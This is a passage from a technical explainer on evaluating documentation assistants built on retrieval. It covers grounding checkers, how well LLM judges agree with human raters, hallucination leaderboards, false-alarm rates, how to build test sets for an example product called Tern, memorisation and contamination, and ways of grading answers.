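The software pairs each claim with passages to check it against. These can be the passages the answer cites, everything the assistant retrieved, or the results of a new search of the guide. Using only the cited passages tests the citations, while a new search tests whether the guide supports the claim at all.

**Scoring.** A checker takes a claim and its passages and estimates how likely the passages are to support the claim. Some checkers are small models trained only for this task. Vectara's HHEM, for example, gives a score between 0 and 1 and treats anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Other checkers, called judges, are general language models given the same material and written instructions. The small models are cheaper and faster, but a judge can be given new instructions without training.

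The software combines the scores for individual claims into a verdict on the whole answer. Suppose the three claims score 0.97, 0.91 and 0.04. Two of the three pass, so the answer is 67% grounded. The average score, 0.64, would pass a threshold of 0.5, even though the claim about restoring files is false and could lose somebody a morning's work. A stricter rule rejects the whole answer if any claim fails. This is safer for a program that can destroy data, but it also rejects more correct answers, especially long ones, because each additional claim is another chance for the checker to make a mistake.

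A company can also use the scores to choose between answers. Gao and colleagues had the model write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. This raised recall from 73.6% to 84.8% and left correctness about the same.

### Where the check goes wrong

Splitting can lose context. "Administrators can raise this to 90" doesn't specify what "this" refers to. If the splitting model rewrites the sentence as "Administrators can raise the number of backups to 90", the checker will reject a claim that the assistant never made. Rewriting can also drop a condition. Without its opening words, "In Tern 4, the program keeps backups for 14 days" becomes a false claim about Tern 5. Wallat and colleagues found citations attached to single words, such as "novel", where even a person would struggle to identify the claim.

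A checker that relies on similar wording will give a false claim a high score if it differs from the documentation only by a negation, as "Tern can back up network drives" differs from "Tern cannot back up network drives". Entailment models are trained to detect the difference, but common tests may not show how well they do it. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), an audit of automatic checkers, found that simple measures of shared words or similar embeddings did about as well as trained checkers once margins of error were considered, at least on familiar kinds of data. A test on which word matching does this well probably contains few claims that are wrong because of one small word.

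Conditions are also difficult to check, because whether the guide supports a claim can depend on who is asking. If only administrators can change the retention period, the guide supports "You can set a period of up to 90 days" for administrators but not for other users. The checker usually doesn't have the user's role, so it has to guess whether to pass the claim.

The checker often reads the same damaged table text as the model that wrote the answer. If a table has lost its headings, the checker can't distinguish the default from the maximum either. An assistant that copied the misconverted "1100" from the Gujarat report would pass the check, because the converted text contains that number. The checker would have to compare the answer with the original page to find the error.

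Some claims also need support from more than one page. Suppose that, according to Tern's restore page, users can restore any backup the program still has, and according to its retention page, the program keeps backups for 30 days. Together these entail "You can get back a file from three weeks ago", but neither does alone. A checker that reads one passage at a time will reject the claim. Joining the passages solves this unless the combined text is too long. *ALiiCE* notes that this text can exceed what an entailment model can read, so the model loses some of the evidence or is distracted by the rest.

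### How well checkers agree with people

Researchers test a checker by comparing its labels with human ones, often using balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of grounded texts that the checker passes and the share of ungrounded texts that it flags. A checker that passes everything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

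*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a deliberately hard test built from summaries by ten language models. It keeps the articles whose summaries popular checkers disagreed on most. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination, marked the unsupported parts of 660 summaries. They used three labels: "unwanted" for clear errors, "benign" for additions that the article doesn't support but that are true or sensible, and "questionable" for cases where people could reasonably differ.

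The best checker, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and several were at or below 51%. A company should expect much better figures on ordinary answers, because the team left out the easy cases. The team also used some of the checkers to select the articles, which put those checkers at a disadvantage.

The annotators had trouble agreeing too. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they sometimes scored as low as 0 in the first round. After they discussed their differences, their agreement reached 0.75 for telling clear errors from fully supported summaries, and 0.58 when the harder categories were included. Part of a checker's apparent error is therefore disagreement about what counts as support.

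Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared checkers on FaithBench and three more typical collections of summaries. GPT-4o had the best average balanced accuracy, 77.4%, when it read each summary as a whole. It scored 73.0% when summaries were first split into claims, though its instructions were also different for that test. Splitting raised the accuracy of one small checker, MiniCheck-Roberta-L, from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered that of a larger version from 73.5% to 71.2%. A company using a strong model as its judge therefore can't assume that splitting improves the verdict, although it does make it easier to see which sentence failed.

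The same team then built FaithJudge, which gives the judge other summaries of the same article as examples, with the errors that people marked in them. On FaithBench, this raised the balanced accuracy of the model o3-mini-high from 68.8% to 84.0%. The judge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 fully supported ones (13%).

FaithJudge needs human annotations for the same text it checks an answer against. Collecting them is impractical for a new question, but users of a program ask many of the same questions. Tern's makers could mark the errors in ten answers to "How do I restore a file?" and give the marked answers to the judge whenever it checks another answer to that question.

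A similar comparison is available for the judges in FACTS Grounding v2, one of a set of tests that Google runs. In this test, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a model must answer a request using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the response is grounded, and a single ungrounded claim fails it. The model's score is the average of the two judges' pass rates, adjusted for evasive responses.

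The team compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The published percentages imply that people rated 252 as grounded and 68 as ungrounded, and that the judges did as follows:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) | 44% |

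The best two of the 13 combinations of model and instructions that Cheng and colleagues tried as judges had F1 scores of 50 and 46 out of 100 on ungrounded responses. They agreed with people 72% and 76% of the time, less than the 79% that a judge would get by passing every response. Plain agreement is therefore a poor way to choose a judge, and Cheng and colleagues instead used a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses.

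A judge with this error rate can still help compare models, because many of its mistakes average out over hundreds of responses. It is much less suitable for deciding whether to send a particular answer to a user.

### Evasive answers and conflicting leaderboards

A model can avoid ungrounded claims by saying almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and a model might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This reply is grounded but useless. "Tern has settings for backups" would be equally useless to someone who asked how long Tern keeps its backups. The judges therefore also decide whether each response properly addresses the request, and they count any that do not as failures, even if they are fully grounded.

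In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score, at 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9%, GPT-5 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, which are too close to separate. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and o3 36.2%. Newer models have since replaced these at the top of the field, but the results show that a newer model isn't always more faithful to a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored well above Gemini 2.5 Pro on answering from memory and on using web search, but below it on grounding.

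The scores probably understate how often the models' responses were grounded. If the judges wrongly flag grounded responses as often as they did in the comparison with people, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78%. This estimate is rough because the judges' error rates probably vary from model to model, but a score of 74.2% shouldn't be read as one ungrounded answer in four.

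Vectara's leaderboard, in a version released at about the same time, gives a very different picture. Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries and didn't make the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and the small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first with 3.3%. The two leaderboards differ in almost every part of their design:

| | FACTS Grounding v2 | Vectara |
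|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions about a document, summarise it or rewrite it | Summarise an article in at most a fifth of its length |
| Checker | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | HHEM |
| Response that avoids the task | Counts as a failure | A refusal is left out of the hallucination rate and reported separately |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% pass | 86.4% pass |

Vectara's instructions also tell models not to infer anything. A model that connects facts and draws conclusions will break this rule more often than one that shortens sentences, which may be why several reasoning models did badly. Rankings also depend on what counts as a hallucination. In FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted errors, but tied for seventh when they also counted questionable and benign ones.

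The choice of checker also affects how models rank. Tamber and colleagues compared each method's ranking of ten models, which form 45 pairs, with the human annotators' ranking. FaithJudge ordered 6 pairs differently from the annotators, and Vectara's existing leaderboard ordered 16 differently. Most of the team worked at Vectara, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of its checker.

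In a small test of three judges, Tamber and colleagues found little sign that judges favour their own company's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini-high above itself, and o3-mini-high ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first. One might suspect such a bias because Gemini models took the top two places on a Google leaderboard with a Gemini judge.

FACTS is the more relevant of the two leaderboards for a documentation assistant because it includes questions and penalises evasive answers. Neither leaderboard tests whether the assistant can find the right page, because both give every model the document it needs.

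### How many flags are right

Even a good checker produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose Tern's assistant makes 10,000 claims in a month, of which 3% are ungrounded. Suppose also that the checker catches 80% of the ungrounded claims and wrongly flags 5% of the grounded ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Grounded | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
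| Total | 725 | 9,275 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 725 flags are right, or 33%, because there are so many more grounded claims to make mistakes about. If *b* is the share of claims that are ungrounded, *s* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of grounded claims that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

When 20% of an assistant's claims are ungrounded, 80% of the same checker's flags are correct. When only 1% are ungrounded, just 14% of its flags are correct. A checker that does well on a test set with many errors can therefore produce mostly false alarms when it checks a good assistant.

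Real checkers may do worse than the one in this example. On its hard summaries, FaithJudge caught 81% of the unsupported ones and wrongly flagged 13% of the rest. At those rates, there would be about 1,530 flags, and only 16% of them would be right.

The check still helps, since only 0.65% of the claims that pass are ungrounded, compared with 3% of all claims before the check. But the company can't tell which 60 of the passed claims are ungrounded, and it would have to read about 155 passed claims on average to find one by hand.

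False alarms also add up within an answer. If the company withholds any answer with a flagged claim, and the checker's mistakes are independent, it will withhold 23% of fully grounded answers with five claims and 40% of those with ten. Adjusting the threshold to reduce false alarms lets more errors through, and choosing a threshold with a guarantee takes further statistical work.

Requiring two checkers to agree before flagging a claim would make the flags more reliable if the checkers' mistakes were independent. With the rates in the table, both would flag 192 of the ungrounded claims and about 24 of the grounded ones, so 89% of the flags would be right, but they would miss 108 ungrounded claims instead of 60. In practice, checkers share many of their mistakes, especially when they read the same damaged table. On FaithBench, majority votes of three or four models scored 80 to 81%, while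 o3-mini-high alone scored 84%.

How the company handles flags matters as much as how many there are. Deleting every flagged claim would remove 485 good ones, probably including common-sense advice such as "Copy the current file first", and an answer without that advice is better grounded but more dangerous. It is safer to search the guide again first, since this may find the passage that the checker needed. A person can then review the remaining flags. Reviewing all 725 would take about 12 hours a month at a minute each, and the company could start with those in answers about restoring or deleting files.

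## Test questions that represent real users

Software can check grounding without a known right answer. To measure how often an assistant is correct, a company needs a test set of questions whose answers people have already worked out. The choice of questions matters because an assistant can do very well on questions someone wrote while reading the guide and much worse on the ones users type.

### What a test item contains

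Suppose an administrator types "can it hold onto old backups for 90 days?" into Tern's assistant. Tern's makers could turn this into a test item with seven fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | "can it hold onto old backups for 90 days?" |
| User | Administrator, Tern 5.2, no earlier messages |
| Guide | Saved copy of the version 5 guide |
| Supporting passage | Settings table on the backup retention page |
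| Answerable from the guide | Yes |
| Answer according to the guide | Yes, the maximum is 90 days |
| Reference answer | No, the maximum is 60 days |

Each test question keeps the user's wording, because vague phrases and spelling mistakes are part of what makes searching hard. A question from the middle of a conversation also needs the earlier messages. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 110 conversations, 26 of them about a cloud provider's technical documentation. The best search method found 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions but only 47% for later ones, even after a language model had rewritten the questions to make sense on their own. A test of only opening questions would miss this weakness.

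The item includes a saved copy of the guide because a correct answer can become wrong when help pages change. *WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) includes a copy of Wix's help articles along with its questions, so that everyone tests against the same text.

The item has two answers because the guide is wrong about the maximum. Experts writing answers for WixQA had to copy from the articles as much as possible and use nothing from their own experience. Under those rules, the reference answer would be "yes", and an assistant that gave the true maximum would lose marks. Recording both answers lets the company separate the assistant's mistakes from the guide's, but somebody has to try the setting in Tern to find the correct answer.

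Recording the supporting passages for each test question helps show whether a wrong answer came from the search or from the writing. Lists of these passages are rarely complete, since several pages may state the same fact. In *EvidenT*, Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Bloomberg had experts mark documents sufficient for each answer. They counted an answer as supported if it cited at least one of these documents, and did not penalise other citations. This avoids punishing an assistant for finding a different good page, but it also passes an answer that cites one good page and several irrelevant ones.

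If the guide doesn't answer the question, the item should specify the right response, such as declining, correcting a false premise or asking what the user means.

### Where the questions come from

Support logs are the most direct record of what users ask, but turning them into a test can remove much of what makes them realistic. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 conversations with ChatGPT about software development. Only 17.1% were suitable for a test that required a single, evidence-supported answer that would not change over time. Those requirements make grading easier, but they would exclude many questions about Tern, where the answer can change with each release and there may be two good ways to recover a file. Logs also leave out people who gave up without contacting anyone.

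Before a company launches its assistant, it has no logs to draw test questions from, but it can ask future users for them. For *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) surveyed students at the Warsaw University of Technology about questions they had recently needed answered, and collected 322 questions from 89 people.

Forums offer real questions with answers the asker has accepted, but their users are often more experienced than a typical user of a program like Tern. *The TechQA Dataset* (Chakravarti, Castelli and colleagues, 2019) describes the people asking on IBM's forums as overwhelmingly knowledgeable, and says they have already tried and failed to find an answer. Their questions average 53 words and often give version numbers and error messages. The Stack Overflow questions in *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) average 350 to 500 tokens, depending on the subject,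 and many contain code. Forum questions like these are good tests of troubleshooting, but a beginner who has lost a file is more likely to type "how do i get my file back".

Experts on the program are the best people to write reference answers. They can also supply questions about rare but dangerous situations that may not appear in a few months of logs. But an expert knows that Tern calls the setting the "backup retention period" and will tend to use that name in a question, which makes the answer easier to find by searching.

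The cheapest way to get test questions is to have a language model write them from the guide. These questions can sound quite unlike those of a real user. One in *Automated Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Task-Specific Exam Generation* (2024) begins, "You are an AWS engineer responsible for managing an ECS cluster." More importantly, anyone who writes a question from a passage tends to reuse its words. A model reading Tern's retention page might write, "What is the maximum backup retention period that an administrator can set?" Almost every important word in that question is on the page, so even a simple word search will find the page.

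Kucia and Gawlik compared the students' questions with ones that Google's Gemini Notebook wrote from the faculty's web pages and documents:

| | Written by the model | Written by students |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| No single page to answer from | 0% | 49% |
| Right page among the top five results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

The last row covers only questions for which a relevant page existed. Typical student questions were "Session end date?" and "Timetable?" Many of the 49% needed live or personal information, such as a student's own timetable, so the share for a software guide could be much lower, though it would not be zero.

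Students also asked repeatedly about the same few pages. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have found the right one 54.5% of the time, matching the best search method. The model had spread its questions across 165 pages, so the same approach would have worked for only 23.3% of them.

Testing only on the model's questions could have led the developers to the wrong design. Adding BM25 to an embedding search raised its success rate on those questions from 84.9% to 89.6%. On the students' questions, the rate fell from 54.5% to 52.7%, a difference of only three questions, and each search took 2.7 seconds instead of 1.6.

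Word search also looks much better on model-written questions in the results that Cohen and colleagues report. They measured how much of the information needed for the reference answer was in the retrieved articles:

| Wix questions | BM25 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model from one article | 95% | 97% |
| Taken from chatbot conversations | 55% | 67% |
| Sent by customers, with answers by experts | 73% | 81% |

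A company that tested with only the model's questions would conclude that embeddings were hardly worth adding. Reused wording probably isn't the only reason for the high scores, because each of the model's questions needs only one article, while 27% of the expert answers draw on more than one.

Model-written questions can still be useful for some comparisons. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared them with human questions across four collections, including 94 real questions to an assistant for Launchpad, a software product from Pega. The systems did worse on the human questions, but four retrieval settings generally ranked in a similar order on both kinds. These settings differed mainly in how many passages the search returned, so this doesn't contradict the Warsaw result, where the searches themselves differed. Rankings of language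 models often disagreed between the two kinds of question and were sometimes reversed. GPT-4o had written the synthetic questions and answers, which may have favoured models with a similar style.

A question written from a page is also answerable by design, though the answer can be "no". About a third of Wix's articles describe features that Wix may not support, and GPT-4o wrote questions about whether it does. But a model can't write "Does Tern encrypt its backups?" from a page of Tern's guide, because no page covers that. One way to create questions the guide can't answer is to remove a page from a copy of it and ask the questions written from that page, after checking that no other page answers them.

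### Public test sets

Besides the three test sets above, two recent ones are also based on technical documents. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) extends the IBM conversations with more questions that are unanswerable or unclear. *From Chunks to Functional Evidence* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small test about OpenROAD, an open-source program for designing computer chips.

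| Test set | Questions | Documents | Includes unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechQA | 1,400 | 801,998 IBM support documents | Yes |
| WixQA | 200 expert-written, 200 simulated, 6,221 synthetic | 6,221 help articles | No |
| FreshStack | 672 | Files from 4 to 10 GitHub projects for each of five subjects | No |
| MTRAG-UN | 666 | Six collections, including cloud documentation | Yes, 28% wholly or partly |
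| EDADocEval-QA | 100 | 33 OpenROAD documents | None reported |

The construction of TechQA, a dataset now mainly of historical interest, shows how many real questions a team may have to discard. IBM researchers started with 276,968 forum questions. Of these, 57,990 had an accepted answer, and 15,918 had one that linked to an IBM support document. Annotators then looked for the accepted answer in the linked document and rejected questions whose answers were very long or came from several places. This left just over 1,000 questions with answers.

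For each question, TechQA supplies 50 documents found by a search engine. A question is "unanswerable" if none of the 50 contains the answer, even though one of the other 800,000 documents may well contain it. TechQA therefore tests whether a model can tell that the search has failed, not whether it can tell that the documentation lacks the answer.

WixQA is much closer to the work of a documentation assistant. The expert-written set pairs real customer questions with detailed answers. Three other experts reviewed each answer, and two senior experts then checked the whole set. For the simulated set, a language model condensed chatbot conversations into short questions and answers. After a filter removed ambiguous questions and those the articles couldn't answer, annotators followed the steps in each answer to check that they worked. For the synthetic set, GPT-4o wrote one question and answer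 from each article. Two experts checked 250 of these and found over 90% correct, so several hundred of the 6,221 answers may be wrong.

The agent that Suresh and colleagues tested scored 96 out of 100 on the expert-written questions, which leaves little room for improvement. *Corpus2Skill* (2026) and *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026), for example, still use these questions to compare agents.

FreshStack covers five programming subjects, such as the game engine Godot. GPT-4o broke each accepted Stack Overflow answer into the facts a good answer needs, usually three or four, and marked which passages from GitHub supported each fact. An expert who checked 60 questions found the facts mostly accurate, but rejected about 17% of the passages marked as supporting them. The team began with 1,149 questions and dropped any question with a fact that no passage supported. The questions date from January 2023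 to June 2024, but the team copied the GitHub files in October 2024, so some files may describe a later version of the software than the user had.

The best search methods found 63% to 75% of the required facts in their top 20 passages, depending on the subject. When the search could also use the accepted answer, it found 81% to 89%, so ordinary searches missed many relevant passages that were available.

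In MTRAG-UN, GPT-OSS-120B was the best of 13 open-weight models, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.92 for the reference answers. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3 were fairly good at declining unanswerable questions. All the models did badly on unclear questions, because they tended to guess what the user meant and answer.

Qiu and colleagues' system scored 93.6 out of 100 on the OpenROAD questions, compared with 88.3 for a basic pipeline. The same model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote and graded the answers, so the scores may be too generous. The system scored 79.6 on ORD-MMBench, a public test on chip-design documentation in which some questions include screenshots. The other sets in the table contain only text, although users of any program may send a screenshot instead of describing an error.

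### Answers the model has memorised

Public test sets are also prone to contamination. If a model's training text included the questions, the answers or the documentation, the model may answer from memory. A high score is then weak evidence of how well the assistant will handle a guide the model has never seen. Answers from memory can also hide a broken search until a new release changes the facts.

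The simplest check is to ask the same questions without supplying any documents. Averaged over FreshStack's five subjects, GPT-4.1's answers contained 60% of the required facts with no documents, 63% with passages from a combination of four searches, and 68% when the search could use the accepted answer. Someone who saw only the 63% might credit the search with facts that the model could mostly supply by itself.

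GPT-4.1 also did better without documents than the older GPT-4o, whose training text ended before many of the questions appeared. The team suspects that GPT-4.1's later training cutoff explains this, though it may also be a better model. A model can also use general programming skill to work out a correct answer that was never in its training text, so success without documents doesn't prove memorisation.

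On some tests, models can rely much less on memory. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (2026) tested models on what software projects can do. Without documentation, their balanced accuracy on one task averaged 48.7%, about the same as guessing.

Another check is to compare a model's answers to questions from before and after its training cutoff. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) did this with StackRepoQA, which matches 1,318 Stack Overflow questions to 134 open-source Java projects. Two models answered 482 of the questions without any documents or code, and language models graded the answers from 1 to 10.

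| Model | Questions before the cutoff | Questions after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.59 | 5.44 |
| GPT-4o | 6.97 | 5.97 |

Both drops are too large to be due to chance. The newer questions may also have been harder, since people had already asked many of the common ones about these projects. But several answers closely repeated the accepted answer on Stack Overflow, including its distinctive phrases, which is better evidence of memorisation than the drops alone.

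The team also gave Claude tools for searching the projects' code. When it had to ignore what it had learned in training, it scored 6.11, less than the 6.54 it had scored with no code. When it could use both the tools and its training, it scored 6.95. Retrieval therefore helped, but much of Claude's performance came from its training.

*Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends designing test sets so that models can't answer from their own knowledge. This is good advice for comparing search methods, but a company testing its own assistant should keep questions the model can answer that way, because users will ask them. It should label these questions and report their results separately. It should also keep all its test questions private so they don't end up in a later model's training data.

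### A test plan for Tern

Suppose Tern's makers decide on 400 test questions. They take 260 from support logs and 60 from Tern's user forum. Experts write another 60, mainly about mistakes that could destroy files. A model writes the last 20 from pages that nobody has asked about, and a colleague who hasn't read those pages rewords the questions. The team records each question's source to see whether the assistant does better on questions written by people who know the guide.

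| Topic | Share of real questions | Answerable | Guide is silent | False premise | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring files | 20% | 84 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 120 |
| Setting up backups | 35% | 70 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 100 |
| Retention and storage | 15% | 56 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 80 |
| Error messages | 26% | 42 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Security and accounts | 4% | 20 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 100% | 272 | 68 | 28 | 32 | 400 |

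Questions about restoring files make up a larger share of the test set than of the logs, because wrong answers on that topic do the most harm. The set also has extra security questions, because security's 4% share of the logs would give only 16 questions out of 400. Within each topic, the mix of answerable and other questions is roughly the same as in the logs.

The test set has 300 questions from users of Tern 5.2 and 100 from users of Tern 4, with the same three-to-one ratio in every topic. In half of each group, users name their version in the question. For the rest, the program supplies it. "How long does Tern keep backups?" appears in both groups, and the reference answer is 30 days for Tern 5.2 and 14 days for Tern 4.

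The 272 answerable questions fall into three levels of difficulty: 92 need one passage and use the guide's own terms, 100 need one passage but use different words, and 80 need several passages or depend on an earlier message. Zhang and colleagues instead call a question difficult if any of four strong models gets it wrong. That label would go out of date with each new model, but the number of passages a question needs changes only when the guide does.

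The 68 questions that the guide doesn't answer also vary in difficulty. For 50, the guide discusses the subject but leaves out the answer. For example, it might give the retention period as 30 days without stating whether the period starts when Tern makes the backup or when the user deletes the file. The search will return relevant pages for these questions, which makes declining to answer harder. The other 18 are about subjects the guide never mentions, such as encryption.

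Before testing the assistant, the team asks its model the 272 answerable questions without the guide. Suppose the model gets 102 right. With the guide, the assistant gets 99 of those 102 and 146 of the other 170 right, for a total of 245, or 90%. Its accuracy on the 170 questions that depended on the guide is 86%, which better indicates how it will handle facts that are new in the next release.

To estimate accuracy for real users, the team has to correct for the extra questions in some topics. If *w* is a topic's share of real questions and *a* is the assistant's accuracy on that topic, the estimate is

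accuracy = Σ w × a

Suppose the assistant correctly answers 80% of the questions about restoring files, 95% about setting up backups, 90% about retention, 85% about error messages and 60% about security. It gets 338 of the 400 right, or 84.5%, but the weighted estimate is 87.3%. The team should still report the 80% for restoring files separately, because the average doesn't show it.

Developers need a separate set of questions for adjusting the prompt and the search. If they use these 400 test questions, they will gradually fit the assistant to them, and the score will rise faster than the quality of its answers to new questions.

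The set also needs maintenance. When release 5.3 comes out, staff can use the supporting passages to find the items whose pages have changed. They must also retest the important settings in the program itself, since the guide may not record every change.

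## Grading answers

A test set supplies the right answer to each question, but a person or a program still has to decide whether the assistant's answer is good enough. Suppose a user of Tern 5.2 has spent the morning editing a report and asks how to get yesterday's version back. Tern's experts have tried the procedure in the program and written this reference answer:

> Open Backups, select yesterday's backup, choose the file and click Restore. Restoring replaces the current file, so copy it first.

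The assistant gives only the opening sentence. Its steps are accurate, but a user who follows them loses the morning's work.

The table compares four ways to grade this answer and the reply "Yes, you can keep backups for up to 90 days", which repeats the outdated maximum in the guide.

| Grading method | Missing warning | Outdated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the words shared with the reference answer | Lowers the score, but rewording a good answer can lower it more | Hardly lowers the score |
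| A judge that compares the answer with the reference answer | Fails the answer if the judge considers the warning essential | Fails the answer if the reference answer gives 60 days |
| A checklist of required facts | Fails the answer if the warning is on the list | Fails the answer if the list gives 60 days |
| Carrying out the steps | Fails the answer if the tester edits the file after the backup and checks whether the edits survive | Fails the answer, because Tern rejects 90 |

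The judge and the checklist can detect the outdated maximum only if the experts took the figure from Tern itself rather than from the guide.

### Word overlap

The cheapest method counts the words that an answer shares with the reference answer. A common version is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference answer)

The reference answer about restoring has 20 words. Three possible answers score as follows:

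| Answer | Words | Shared words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right steps with no warning | 11 | 11 | 0.71 |
| "Make a copy of today's file first, because Tern will overwrite it. Then go to Backups, pick yesterday's date, find your report and press Restore." | 25 | 8 | 0.36 |
| The right steps, followed by "Restoring never replaces the current file." | 17 | 16 | 0.86 |

The only safe answer scores lowest because its wording differs from the reference answer, and the answer with a dangerous falsehood scores highest. "Yes, you can keep backups for up to 90 days" scores 0.80 against "No, you can keep backups for up to 60 days", although "Yes" and "90" make it wrong. BLEU and ROUGE, which count matching sequences of words, have similar weaknesses.

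In real tests, too, a model can share more words with the reference answers without being more accurate. On the expert-written Wix questions, Cohen and colleagues compared four models that used embedding search. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest word overlap (0.43) but the lowest factuality score from a judge (0.76), while GPT-4o had the lowest overlap (0.37) and the highest factuality (0.85). Wix's experts copied the wording of the help articles, so a model that also copied would have gained overlap without being any more accurate. In *RIT-RAG*, Pulivarthi, Biswal and colleagues (2026) tested several assistants on the same questions with a different judge. Two assistants were each right 79.5% of the time, but one used 43% of the reference answers' words and the other used 21%.

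Word scores can also stay flat when answers improve. Mereu, Carcangiu and colleagues (2026) asked five models 101 questions about a Unity toolkit for building virtual reality programs, supplying between zero and 12 documents. Two measures of similarity to the reference answers, one based on words and one on characters, barely changed as the number of documents rose. A GPT-4o judge's scores were significantly higher with four documents than with none, and highest with 12, though two of the five models showed no significant gain. The team concluded that the word and character measures had missed a real improvement. That is probably right, but no person graded the answers, so the experiment cannot confirm that the judge's higher scores reflected better answers.

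Exact matching is still useful when the answer must contain a particular string, such as a command or the name of a setting. A program can check for a string such as "60 days" with almost no computation.

### How well judges agree with experts

A judge that receives the question, the reference answer and the assistant's answer can recognise that "overwrite" and "replace" mean the same thing here. How it treats a missing warning depends on its instructions. Cohen and colleagues' judge gives the second-highest mark to an answer that lacks only minor details. For questions about IBM's products, Pulivarthi and colleagues told their judge that "minor omissions of secondary details are acceptable." Under either rule, the judge has to decide whether the warning is minor. Tern's makers would do better to state in the instructions that an answer fails if it leaves out a risk of data loss.

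Two studies of technical documentation have compared LLM judges with human experts. In *Generative AI for Technical Writing*, de Souza, Nikolaev and Koponen (2025) collected 72 texts that three models had written from the documentation of a Nokia product for programming mobile networks. Some were short answers and others were whole pages. A technical writer started each text at 1 and deducted points for errors. The largest deduction, 0.75, was for errors that could harm the company's image, such as leaving out a privacy reminder. A GPT-4 judge graded the same texts from 0 to 1.

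The team then estimated how closely each automatic score followed the writer's, on a scale from −1 to 1. The estimate was 0.27 for the judge, 0.20 for the share of the reference's words that appeared in the text, and −0.33 for BLEU. Each estimate adjusts for the other scores, and BLEU is similar to the other word measures, so its negative figure does not mean that better texts generally had lower BLEU scores. The judge followed the writer most closely, but with 72 texts, the difference between 0.27 and 0.20 means little.

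In one case, the writer and the judge disagreed about an omission. The request was for an example of attaching a device to a network slice, a part of a network reserved for a particular use. The reference text mentioned that the user needs an active slice first, but the answer didn't. The writer gave the answer full marks, reasoning that the note belonged on the documentation page and wasn't needed in reply to a direct question. The judge gave it 0.25. The judge had the better argument, because people who ask an assistant have often not read the page. But its mark did not fit its explanation, which called the answer correct but not entirely complete. On the judge's scale, a correct answer earns 0.75, and 0.25 means major errors.

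The judge also gave almost every text a mark of either 0.25 or 0.75, and never gave 0.5. A company that uses a judge should therefore read some of the judge's explanations rather than rely only on the average mark.

Khamsepour and colleagues got much closer agreement for QAMR, the chatbot they built for Ciena. They worked with the company to write eight instructions for the judge, which fall into four groups:

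- The answer and the reference answer must agree on the facts.
- Values and units must match, so an answer in seconds fails if the reference is in decibel-milliwatts.
- Differences in length and order don't matter if the core meaning is the same.
- The answer must admit it when the documents contain no answer, and must not claim this when they do.

To test the judge, Ciena's experts labelled one answer to each of the 88 questions as adequate or inadequate. The correlation between their labels and the judge's scores was 0.88. For the 159 questions about public documents, a single independent annotator labelled the answers, and the correlation was 0.75.

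These strong results show only that the judge can compare two texts. The experts labelled each answer by how closely it matched the reference answer, so if the reference had repeated an error in the documentation, both the experts and the judge would have rated an answer with the same error highly. A correlation also does not show whether a judge is too generous, because adding 0.1 to every score would leave it unchanged. Nor does a single figure for all 88 answers show whether the judge detects some errors, such as wrong numbers, better than others, such as missing warnings.

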